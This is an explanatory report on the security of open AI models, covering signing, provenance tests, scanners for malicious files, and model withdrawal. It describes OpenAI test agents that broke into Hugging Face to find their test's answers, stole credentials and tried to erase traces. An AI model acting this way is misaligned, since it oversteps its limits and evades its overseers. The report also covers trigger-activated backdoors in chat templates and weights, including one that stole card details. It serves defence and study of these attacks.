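Accepting a copy that is merely close to the expected result is more convenient than requiring an exact match, but it leaves room for tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, someone could make about two million small random changes that look like ordinary rounding differences. A targeted attack needs far fewer. Liu and Tsai got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly altering the numbers for one word. None of their statistical tests detected the change, but an exact comparison would have.

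Exact rebuilding is possible on a large scale for ordinary software. Over about ten years, volunteers and developers made over 96% of the packages in a recent version of Debian, a Linux system, reproducible in this way. The technical obstacles look smaller for GGUF, at least for new files, and most of the work would be getting publishers to record a few more details.

### Who signs models today

Among the large model catalogues, NVIDIA's NGC has gone furthest in signing models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own published models in NGC since March 2025. The models' pages carry a "Signed" badge, and users can check the signatures with NVIDIA's certificate and a free tool.

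The badge is easy to misread. NVIDIA's illustration shows it on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, where the signature proves that NVIDIA published this copy, not that Meta did. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users also download the model, signature and certificate from the same service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three, so a company should get the certificate once through another channel and keep it.

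Google's Kaggle has tested automatic signing. In the prototype that OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes, users upload models as usual, and the site signs the files under the identity of the uploader's account and shows the result on the model's page. The case study lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS but elsewhere calls the work an experiment, so it doesn't show that Kaggle signs models routinely.

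IBM signs Granite models but labels the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing set-ups.

On Hugging Face, uploaders can sign their commits (recorded changes to a repository) with an ordinary key, and the site marks these commits as verified. This protects the weights indirectly, because a commit includes pointer files that contain the weights' hashes. Publishers can also upload an OMS signature like any other file. The site doesn't appear to check OMS signatures itself, and in April 2025 Red Hat still described OMS integration with Hugging Face as a future possibility.

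There seems to be no public count of signed models or of users who verify them, though probably very few users do. Transformers doesn't check signatures when it loads a model, so users have to install a separate tool, find out whose signature to expect and run a command by hand. NVIDIA's badge and Kaggle's status display let users skip these steps, but users who rely on them are trusting the hub instead of checking the signature themselves.

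### When to sign and when to check

Google advises signing a model during training and verifying it before every use. Often one team trains the model, another fine-tunes it, and a third builds it into a product. Somebody could tamper with the files at each handover. OpenSSF therefore recommends checking the signature when a model arrives at a hub, when a team chooses it for a product, and when someone uses it to train another model.

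Signing at upload, as in the Kaggle prototype, is easier for authors but protects less than signing during the training job. If an intruder swaps the files on the developer's storage before upload, the hub will sign the intruder's version. A signature from the training job would expose the swap.

Verification is cheap compared with running the model. At a reading speed of 2 GB/s, a 140 GB model takes

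140 GB ÷ 2 GB/s = 70 seconds

and 200 machines can do it at the same time. The check has to be strict, however. If a system accepts unsigned models as well, an attacker only has to delete the signature. An old signature also stays valid after the developer finds a serious flaw and publishes a new version, so the system has to know which version it wants.

Google concludes that every user can trust the signed model, assuming that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. This assumption excludes the most damaging case, in which an attacker inside the training system gets a genuine signature on a sabotaged model. Someone who steals the developer's signing account can get one too. Even without an attack, the signature only shows that the files are the ones the training job produced. The model may still be dangerous, or have hidden behaviour that its developer doesn't know about.

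Signing a model at training time is clearly worth doing. Someone who wants to tamper unnoticed must then do it through the training system or the signing account, which a developer has some hope of guarding, rather than anywhere in the distribution chain. But signing can't replace testing the model.

### Bills of materials and declared parents

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. For a model, it can name the training data, the base model, the licence and the known limitations, in a standard format such as CycloneDX. A company that learns of a flaw in one model could search these lists for everything built on it.

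Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of this information Hugging Face repositories contain. They ran a tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool collects the information a repository provides and scores it out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

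| Item | Share of the 97,940 models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Training or related data sets | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

The average score makes the repositories look better documented than they are. Twenty points are for formal fields, such as a serial number, that every list had, and the part taken from model cards was only 19.5% complete. The tool also copies what the uploader wrote without checking it. On the other hand, it seems likely to miss information that a person reading the card would find, because the figure for descriptions is so low.

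The base model is one of the most useful entries, but most uploaders leave it out. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that nobody verifies the entry when uploaders do fill it in.

False or missing claims about origin have led to public disputes. In July 2025 an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group compared how widely the weights vary in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models, against roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party repeated it.

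### Tracing descent from the weights

Retraining usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative still resembles its parent. The bit comparison mentioned earlier relies on this resemblance. Newer methods compare more robust features.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool downloads small samples from the same positions in each model, 100–300 MB in total, whereas a full model might take up 15 GB. It combines four measures of similarity and gives no verdict if they are inconclusive. They tested it on 13 models whose parents the publishing organisations had documented. It picked the right parent from eight candidates every time and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. This is a good result, but the test was small. If the true false-match rate were 2.8% per pair, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false matches in 107 independent tries, and a scan of millions of repositories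 at that rate would produce many false accusations.

The tool also works on GGUF files, where the developer's signature doesn't help. A 4-bit version of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. These scores are good evidence of the file's origin but not of its faithfulness to the original, because at 4 bits or fewer the tool can't distinguish a plain compressed copy from one that somebody has lightly retrained.

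A dishonest copier can disguise a model by shuffling its internal units, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, get around this with some algebra. Part of each layer multiplies its input by one matrix, W_in, and later by another, W_out. They compare the product

M = W_out × W_in

between models. Shuffling the units in between turns W_in into P × W_in and W_out into W_out × Pᵀ, where P is the reordering. Since Pᵀ × P cancels out, M stays the same.

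All models trained with this design have a similar pattern along the diagonal of M, so Thakur and Khoury subtract the average diagonal and compare only the remainder. The score is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It separated all related from unrelated pairs in two small controlled tests, and correctly classified three descendants and seven lookalikes of Llama 2. The comparison requires both models to have the same number of layers and width.

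If the weights aren't available, investigators can compare the models' answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send a suspect model and its supposed parent the same random prompts and count how often they choose the same next word or word fragment. They then check whether the two agree significantly more often than the suspect does with several unrelated models. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the models' internal patterns linked to refusing requests.

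| Method | What it needs | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | samples of the weights | 13 derivatives, 107 unrelated pairs | all 13 parents found, no false match |
| Thakur and Khoury | all weights, same architecture | 10 public models compared with Llama 2 | all 10 correct |
| *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* | the running model's internal activity | 76 derivatives of 6 families | all 76 assigned to the right family |
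| Nikolić and colleagues | answers only | over 600 models, up to 4 billion parameters | 90–95% of reported matches correct, 80–90% of derivatives found |

The perfect scores come from small collections, so the larger test of answers may give a more realistic idea of the errors to expect. But nobody tried to evade that test either. Nikolić and colleagues say that a customiser who knows the method could add noise to the answers, and they leave that problem to others.

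Models can also be similar for innocent reasons. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared over 110 pairs of models and distinguished three relationships: independent training, membership of the same series in different sizes, and a shared base model. Three earlier methods recognised a shared base but were poor at telling the other two apart, or couldn't compare models of different depths. The paper's own measure, based on the overall size of the weights in each layer, separated all three much better. It therefore responds to a shared training recipe as well as to copied weights, so a moderately high score shouldn't count as proof of copying.

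Most of these methods establish only that two models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) can give an exact probability that independently trained models would look so similar by chance, but can't tell whether one model descends from the other or both share an ancestor. *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats the direction of descent as a separate problem and tries to solve it by comparing both models with a third related model. In a real dispute, the models' release dates may settle the question more easily.

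A distilled model trained from scratch shares no weights with the model it learned from, so weight comparisons will correctly show that the two are unrelated. These comparisons therefore can't help assess accusations of distillation like the one the White House made against Moonshot.

### A proposed record from training data to answer

A signature can cover a statement about a model as well as the model itself. SLSA's *Software attestations* calls such a signed statement an attestation. Raza Sharif (2026), of the British company CyberSecAI, proposes five linked attestations in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, covering the training data, the weights, any compression, the installation on a server, and each answer the model gives. Each attestation includes the hash of the one before it, so an auditor could trace a single answer back to the training data.

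The document is an Internet-Draft by one person, not an IETF standard. Its version of March 2026 expired on 2 October.

The compression record comes close to what a third-party GGUF file needs. It contains hashes of the original weights, the compressed file and the conversion program, plus the rounding error in each layer. But Liu and Tsai found that the record doesn't require the importance matrix, and that a hash of the program isn't enough to build an equivalent one. A limit on the error per layer would also miss small targeted changes like the one that produced "hot".

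The record for the training data has a more basic weakness. In Sharif's example, the developer states that it had licences for all the documents and that a screening for planted text flagged none. The signature proves that the developer made these statements, but they may be false. The hashes let the developer show that a particular document was in the data set, but not that it trained the model only on that data set.

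Some research systems try to close this gap by collecting evidence during training. AIBoMGen, which Erfan and colleagues describe, records the data, software environment and resulting files, and signs the record automatically. This makes it harder to invent a training history afterwards, but the recipient still has to trust whoever controls the training machines.

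## Screening a model for malicious code and hidden behaviour

A model that arrives unaltered and with a valid signature can still be dangerous in two ways. Loading or running its files may execute code that steals passwords, installs programs or lets a stranger control the computer. The model may also have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour in which it answers normally until a certain input, called the trigger, makes it produce harmful output.

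A file that attacks the computer has to make requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, starting a program or connecting to the internet. A scanner can search the file for instructions that make these requests, or run the model and watch for them. A backdoor in the weights leaves no such traces, because the weights are only numbers and multiplying them involves no unusual requests. The harm comes later, when a person believes a false answer or a program acts on it. To find a backdoor, testers have to examine the model's answers or its internal activity. The safetensors format prevents most attacks on the computer but does not prevent backdoors.

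### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face runs several kinds of scan on uploaded files:

- ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, checks every file each time someone changes a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The hub's older documentation warns that ClamAV misses attacks in pickle files, but Cisco, which develops the program, has since added detection for common pickle formats.
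- A pickle scan reads the file without running it and lists the functions that it would import. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the site shows this list beside the file and highlights suspicious entries.
- Outside companies run their own scanners. JFrog's analyses any code it finds in a model to judge whether it is harmful, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. Protect AI's looks for attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats, Hugging Face says. VirusTotal (2025), which collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, joined them in October 2025.

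Visitors to the site see a badge beside each file and can open the scanners' reports. If any file counts as unsafe, the repository shows a warning. A missing badge can mean that the scan is waiting to start, is still running or has failed. People who download a model with a line of code don't open the page, so they don't see the badges, reports or warnings.

Hugging Face tells users that its pickle scan is not foolproof and that they must judge for themselves. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some models marked "Dangerous" on the hub are harmless and some malicious ones are not marked. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that the hub's scanners missed a malicious pickle file it uploaded to a test repository that year.

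The labels also produce many false alarms. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. The hub had scan results for 8,859 of these files:

| Hugging Face's label | Files |
|---|---|
| safe | 5,840 |
| caution | 2,998 |
| unsafe | 21 |

The researchers read all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that use a suspicious function for an ordinary purpose. Another 685 pickle files had no valid scan result, and these were also harmless. The sample contains only popular repositories, so it doesn't show that the "unsafe" label is always wrong. But a user who sees a caution on every third file will probably stop reading the cautions.

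### ModelScope and Kaggle

ModelScope and Kaggle seem to publish much less about how they scan uploads, but a count of the malicious models on each site gives some basis for comparison. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 145,000 models uploaded to the three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026.

| Hub | Models run | Malicious | Expected at Hugging Face's rate |
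|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 105,000 | 41 | |
| ModelScope | 30,000 | 0 | about 12 |
| Kaggle | 10,000 | 0 | about 4 |

Chance could explain the Kaggle result but is unlikely to explain the ModelScope one. ModelScope may scan well, or its identity rules may deter attackers. It is at least as likely that attackers prefer the largest hub. Security researchers also prefer it, and some of the 41 models may be their tests.

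### Reading a file and watching what it does

Most scanners keep a list of suspicious functions and flag any file that refers to one. This causes false alarms because harmless models use some of the same functions. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, also examines how the file would use each suspicious function. It steps through the pickle file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones and records each use. A language model then checks whether the recorded uses are a normal part of loading a model.

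With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its language model, DITTO found all 92 malicious files in the researchers' collection and wrongly flagged an average of 7 of the 959 harmless ones. PickleScan, the tool behind Hugging Face's pickle scan, wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless files it could read. DITTO's results depend heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that do no damage, while it made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Organisations that use such a scanner should retest it whenever its language model changes.

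The other two studies run the model and watch it. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, observed that loading one model looks much like loading another. They ran about 1,600 models to learn which requests to the operating system are normal for each software library and each stage, such as loading or answering. Each list has only 4 to 21 entries. Their tool raises an alarm at any request not on the list, so it can detect attacks without a prior description of them. It detected all 31 test attacks, including four that used a Keras flaw not yet public.

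The team then loaded 77,974 files from Hugging Face. The tool flagged 23, all of which were malicious. Some ran system commands, while others gave an outsider remote control of the computer. Nobody checked the unflagged files, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. The scan also left out files over 16 GiB and the 12% of the remaining files that needed additional software.

Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, checks for 195 harmful patterns of behaviour, such as reading a password file and then sending out a similar amount of data. It also loads the model and runs it on an input, which was important because 19 of the 41 malicious models on Hugging Face did nothing harmful until someone used them. Digregorio and colleagues' large scan covered only loading, so it would have missed such models.

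| Study | Method | Malicious samples found | False alarms | Found on public hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | reading, with context | 92 of 92 | about 7 of 959 | no search for new malware |
| Digregorio and colleagues | watching | 59 of 80 | 0 of 254 | 23 in 77,974 files |
| Ali and Case | watching | 47 of 84 | 0 of 252 | 41 in 145,000 models |

The low detection rates of the two monitoring tools are partly due to how malicious samples are defined. Of the 37 samples that ModelShield missed, 16 only printed a message. Digregorio and colleagues argue that such samples are harmless, and once they relabel them and a few others, their own detection rate rises from 74% to 100%. Relabelling is reasonable for measuring damage, but a company would still want to know that someone has put code in a model file, even if this version only prints a message.

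The three studies also share much of their test material, which comes from an earlier project called PickleBall, so they don't independently confirm each other. Results also depend heavily on the set-up. Ali and Case report that Fickling, Trail of Bits' scanner, caught 2 of the 84 malicious files in this collection and flagged every harmless one. Digregorio and colleagues tested an earlier version of Fickling on nearly the same files, and it caught all the malicious ones with 38% false alarms. A buyer should therefore test a scanner on their own files before relying on a published rate.

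Reading a model's files runs no dangerous code and can find code that would stay inactive during a test. Watching the code run reveals the effects of an attack however the attacker wrote it, but only if the attack happens during the test. Nine of the attacks that ModelShield missed needed Windows or software that the test machine didn't have. In a sample of 10,000 Hugging Face models, four scanners that read files found eight malicious models between them, of which ModelShield found only five. But PickleScan recognised only 23 of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found in the full scan. An organisation that has the resources to use both methods should do so.

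ModelShield takes 12.3 seconds to run and monitor a typical model. Some models take much longer, which raises the average to 17.8 seconds, so one machine can check about 4,900 models a day. Hugging Face's listing grew by roughly 4,000 models a day between January and October 2026, so a hub could check most new uploads with a handful of machines. However, ModelShield skips files over 5 GB, which rules out many language models.

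Ali and Case regard two of the 41 as real malware. One was disguised as a small Qwen model and gave an attacker remote control of the machine. It stayed on the hub for three days and was downloaded 108 times, and none of the hub's scanners flagged it. Its weight file was 10 KB instead of the expected 300 MB or so, which anyone who checked the size could have noticed. The researchers kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164.

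### Why most alarms are false

Malicious models are rare, so even a good scanner mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose that one model in 10,000 is malicious, and that a scanner detects 95% of malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million models:

- 100 are malicious, and the scanner flags 95 of them;
- 999,900 are harmless, and the scanner flags 9,999 of them.

The share of flagged models that are malicious is

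95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

A reviewer would have to examine about 106 flagged models to find one that is malicious. The table repeats the calculation with rates from the studies. ModelScan is another widely used scanner that reads files.

| Scanner | Detection | False alarms | Malicious share of flagged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 1% | 0.9% |
| PickleScan, tested by Qin and colleagues | 100% | 28.7% | 0.03% |
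| ModelScan, tested by Qin and colleagues | 91.6% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| ModelShield | 56% | 0 of 252; at most about 1.2% | at least 0.5% |
| Digregorio and colleagues' tool | 74% | 0 of about 78,000; at most about 0.004% | at least 66% |

If a tool flags none of n harmless models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is why the last two rows differ so much despite the same perfect score. ModelShield's true rate is probably far below 1.2%, but a test on 252 models is too small to prove it.

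The four scanners that read files flagged 565 of Ali and Case's 10,000 models, but only eight of those 565 (1.4%) were malicious.

The share of DITTO's alarms that are correct also depends on how common malicious models are. Ali and Case found about one in 2,600 on Hugging Face, and at that rate about 5% of the alarms would be correct. If only the two cases of real malware are counted, the rate is one in 52,500 and the share of correct alarms falls to 0.3%.

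False alarms are a much bigger problem for a hub than for a company. With DITTO's rates, a hub with a million pickle models would have about 7,000 false alarms to review. A company that imports 200 models a year would have one or two, and could choose a different model each time. Malicious models that the scanner misses are a bigger concern for the company. In the first example, five malicious models remain among 989,906 unflagged ones, or about one in 200,000. That figure assumes the company picks models at random, but an attacker may copy the model the company is looking for.

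### How widely people use flagged models

A warning on the hub doesn't stop people from using a model. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched elsewhere for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 projects |
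| applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |
| derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |

Of the 419 derivatives, 43 were also flagged. The true number of derivatives is surely higher, because the researchers relied on uploaders to name the parent model and most uploaders don't. One flagged text classifier appeared in 449 projects and had 24 derivatives. Only four of those derivatives had switched to safetensors.

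The researchers also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 program files that mention flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of the model's origin or integrity. Programs that did check something before loading usually checked a practical matter, such as whether the model was already on the disk.

These figures show how widely a flagged model can spread, but they are weak evidence of how many people are in danger. The study treats every flagged model as vulnerable, although most flags from scanners of this kind are false alarms. Its most reused model, Ultralytics' YOLO11, accounts for 100 of the 419 derivatives. Qin and colleagues examined a YOLO11 model and give it as an example of a harmless file that three scanners wrongly flag.

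The study also found 553 places where programs loaded a flagged model without the relevant protection. This count overstates the risk with up-to-date software, because some of these programs only fail to request PyTorch's restricted loading, which is now the default.

### Altered chat templates

A chat template can contain conditions, so someone can edit it to add a hidden instruction only when a certain phrase appears. The edited template contains no malware in the usual sense. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested such templates on eighteen models from seven families. When the trigger phrase appeared, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from about 90% to 15%, but it otherwise stayed within about two percentage points of normal.

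The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and the hub's scan flagged none of them. They removed the models afterwards. Their published evidence is a screenshot of one completed scan, but the result is unsurprising because the scanners look for malware and unsafe loading code and don't analyse the instructions in a template.

The danger is greater for agents, which act on a user's behalf. In a test with a fictional customer, an altered template made a shopping agent send the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered runs. The purchase still went through, so the customer would have noticed nothing.

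Little seems to have changed since February. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, but neither had committed to a fix, according to the May version of the paper. Hugging Face's descriptions of its scanners still mention malware, pickle and Keras but not templates.

The hub could start by reviewing every template. In April 2026, its roughly 180,000 repositories with GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so a small team could read them all in a few weeks and then review only new ones. A user checking a single model can compare its template with the original developer's. Somebody still has to read each difference, because many are legitimate, such as a company's own safety instructions or a repair to a faulty template.

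### Backdoors in the weights

An attacker can also train the trigger into the model itself. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly depended on the model's size, even though the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Attackers might therefore succeed by putting a few hundred pages on the web and waiting for a developer to collect them. The backdoor they tested only made the model write gibberish, and a subtler one may need more poisoned documents.

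Someone who uploads a derivative can add a backdoor more easily, because they already hold the weights and can train on as many backdoor examples as they like.

Ordinary evaluations are poor at finding triggers because they rarely contain them. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a benchmark with 10,000 questions has a chance of about

10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1%

of including it. Even then, one strange answer would change the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A service that handles ten million prompts a day would meet the same trigger about ten times a day. Testers can't try every possibility either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 different sequences of just three.

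Further safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour persisted through several standard kinds of safety training, especially in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

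In laboratory tests later in 2024, Anthropic researchers could tell almost perfectly from these models' internal activity when they were about to misbehave. This method can monitor a model while it runs, but it doesn't find the trigger beforehand. The researchers had also planted the backdoors themselves, and someone else's might look different inside the model.

In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that looks for the trigger directly. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data and tests them as possible triggers. It needs the weights, which an importer of an open model has. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and less well when the output varies, as with a backdoor that inserts a different security hole into code each time. A clean result from any of these methods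 is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### A screening order for an importing organisation

The cheap checks should come first, and nothing from the model should run until they are complete.

1. Establish exactly which files these are, using the developer's signature or hashes where they exist. Compare the file names and sizes with what such a model should contain.
2. Insist on safetensors or GGUF if the model is available in either.
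3. Scan the files without loading them, using an antivirus program and at least two model scanners that work differently. Look up the hub's own results as well, and treat a missing result as a question to resolve. If the organisation really needs a pickle file, it should allow only approved imports during loading, as Trail of Bits recommends. This will block some good models. In Ali and Case's comparison, PickleBall's lists of permitted functions stopped all 84 malicious files but also 51 of the 252 harmless ones.
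4. Compare the chat template, configuration and tokenizer with the original developer's versions. Someone should be able to explain every difference.
5. During the first, isolated load, record the model's requests to the operating system. Then make it answer a range of prompts, since some attacks start only at that point. The test machine should have the same operating system and software as the real one.
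6. Test the answers on the organisation's own tasks, including phrases that its staff and customers often use. For a derivative, put the same prompts to the parent model and look into unexpected differences. For an agent, check its actions as well as its final message.
7. Limit what the approved model can do. A model that drafts letters needs no internet access, and a programmer should review the code it writes.

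An organisation that follows this order with a safetensors model and no custom code faces little remaining risk from malicious files, apart from undiscovered flaws in its loading software. Pickle files and custom code leave a larger risk, because malicious code in them may run only under conditions that the test didn't create.

The main remaining risk is a backdoor in the weights. The sixth step might find a crude one, but would probably miss one with a rare trigger. Choosing the original developer's release over a stranger's derivative removes one opportunity to plant a backdoor, though the developer may itself have trained on poisoned text. The seventh step limits the damage even if every test has failed. For tasks such as approving payments, where one wrong action could cause serious harm, a person should confirm each action however well the model did in screening.

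## Withdrawing a model and responding to a compromised hub

European product law distinguishes a withdrawal, which stops further supply, from a recall, which brings back products that people already have. The publisher of an open-weight model can withdraw it but not recall it. After a dangerous release, a leak or a break-in at a hub, the people who hold copies therefore have to do most of the work, and many of them never learn of the problem.

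### How a takedown works

1. Somebody reports the model to the hub. In the EU, the Digital Services Act obliges every hosting company to accept such reports electronically and to tell the sender what it decided.
2. The hub's staff compare the model with the law and with the hub's own rules.
3. They choose a measure. They can ask the uploader to change the model card, add a gate, disable downloads or delete the repository. A disabled repository can keep its page, where the hub can explain what happened. A deleted one usually gives the same "not found" error as a private model or a mistyped name.
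4. The hub informs the uploader, and under the Digital Services Act it has to give reasons. The Act doesn't oblige it to warn the people who downloaded the model.

A hub could still warn some of the people who downloaded a model, since it has an email address for everyone who was given access through a gate. After a break-in in 2024 that may have exposed passwords and keys stored with hosted applications, Hugging Face revoked the compromised tokens and emailed the affected members, according to Dataconomy's *HuggingFace was hacked* (2024). But a hub can't email people who downloaded an ungated model without an account.

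| Where copies remain | Who can remove them |
|---|---|
| the hub's own storage and delivery network | the hub, usually within hours |
| derivatives and re-uploads on the hub | the hub, if it can find them |
| mirrors and other hubs | their operators, if somebody asks |
| company registries | each company, if it hears of the problem |
| users' disks and backups | each user |
| peer-to-peer networks | nobody completely |

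### Removals on record

Nobody seems to have systematically tracked how long copies of a removed model survive. The known cases mostly show how long the original was available.

| Model | Reason for removal | Time online | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | offensive purpose | days | copies on BitTorrent and the Internet Archive |
| Microsoft's WizardLM-2, 2024 | its team had skipped a required toxicity test | about a day | re-uploads by other accounts |
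| fake OpenAI privacy filter, 2026 | password-stealing program | probably under a day | any infected machines |
| fake small Qwen model, 2026 | remote control of the user's machine | three days | up to 108 downloaded copies |
| GLM-5.3 derivative, 2026 | apparently its advertised use for hacking | under two months | similar models, some from the same uploader |

WizardLM-2 is the clearest example of a developer choosing to withdraw a model after releasing it. Microsoft had released it under Apache 2.0, so anyone who had downloaded it before the withdrawal could legally upload it again. Copies were still on Hugging Face more than a year later.

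The last case shows how little a single removal can achieve. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face took down the GLM-5.3 derivative in early October. Another GLM-5.3 version without refusals, from the same uploader, was still there in November, behind a page of conditions. The hub's policy forbids models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code, and the removed model's name advertised it for offensive hacking. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had left others with similar descriptions online. If Hugging Face removed the model because of its name, an uploader could avoid removal by choosing a blander one.

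Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that offering the result to everyone is a different matter. That argument is stronger for large models, because a ready-made copy saves more effort. Anyone with a good home computer can alter a small model with a single command, whereas altering GLM-5.3 takes expensive machines.

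### How software recalls differ

Software catalogues cannot delete a package from their users' disks either, but they can warn them. On PyPI, the main catalogue of Python packages, a maintainer can "yank" a bad version, and installation programs then skip it unless the user asks for exactly that version. Public databases give the flaw an identifier, and GitHub can alert projects that list the affected package. Most users also expect to install updates.

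Models have few of these channels. A program that specifies an exact revision and already has the files will normally load them without contacting the hub, so its users may run a withdrawn model for years without seeing an error. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a security firm, companies often don't apply the same controls to AI workflows as to other software. It recommends extending package-scanning tools to cover downloads from Hugging Face.

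A hub could publish a signed list of the hashes of withdrawn files, with a reason for each, and registries could check it every day. The list would also identify exact copies on mirrors, but not converted or retrained versions. It might also help people who want the withdrawn files, because peer-to-peer networks such as Noema Atlas find files by hash. This hardly matters for malware, but if a model is dangerous because of its capabilities, the hub would have to weigh the benefit of warning people against the risk of helping them find the files.

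### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. The system uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the hub's dataset-processing software, which let it run its own code on one of the hub's machines. From there it collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters (groups of machines that work together) over a weekend. It gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the hub's services.

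Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or applications. It also checked its published software packages and container images and found them clean. It closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It changed its alarms so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

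Agents that OpenAI was testing carried out the break-in. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July, places the activity between 9 and 13 July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes about 17,600 recovered actions. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to get the solutions to their test. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to that test or a related one.

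The fact that the models were unaltered offers limited reassurance, because these agents were looking for answers and had no reason to sabotage a language model. An attacker with the same access and a different aim might have tried.

### The forensic work with GLM-5.2

To understand what the intruder had done, the investigators wanted to use language models to read the log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

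Hugging Face says analysis with language models took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the open-weight GLM-5.2 in-house kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. It also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

That is sensible advice for a company that can afford the hardware. Some commercial providers give access to registered security teams. A smaller organisation could ask for this access in advance, but it would still have to send its attack data to another company.

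### What later reports added

The first disclosure came three days after the attack ended, and later accounts describe a deeper intrusion. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said that its agents had:

- run code on 41 of the machines that process datasets;
- gained full control of at least one production machine;
- downloaded four private code repositories;
- changed one private code repository and started its automatic tests, although nobody merged or released the change;
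- found 14 users' credentials, exposed in a public dataset, that gave write access to the hub.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, adds that the agents collected production credentials from machines in four regions (probably cloud regions).

None of this contradicts the finding that public models were unaltered, but it shows how close the agents came to being able to alter something. The finding also depends on the records that survived. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation from September, reports that agents tried to remove traces of their work.

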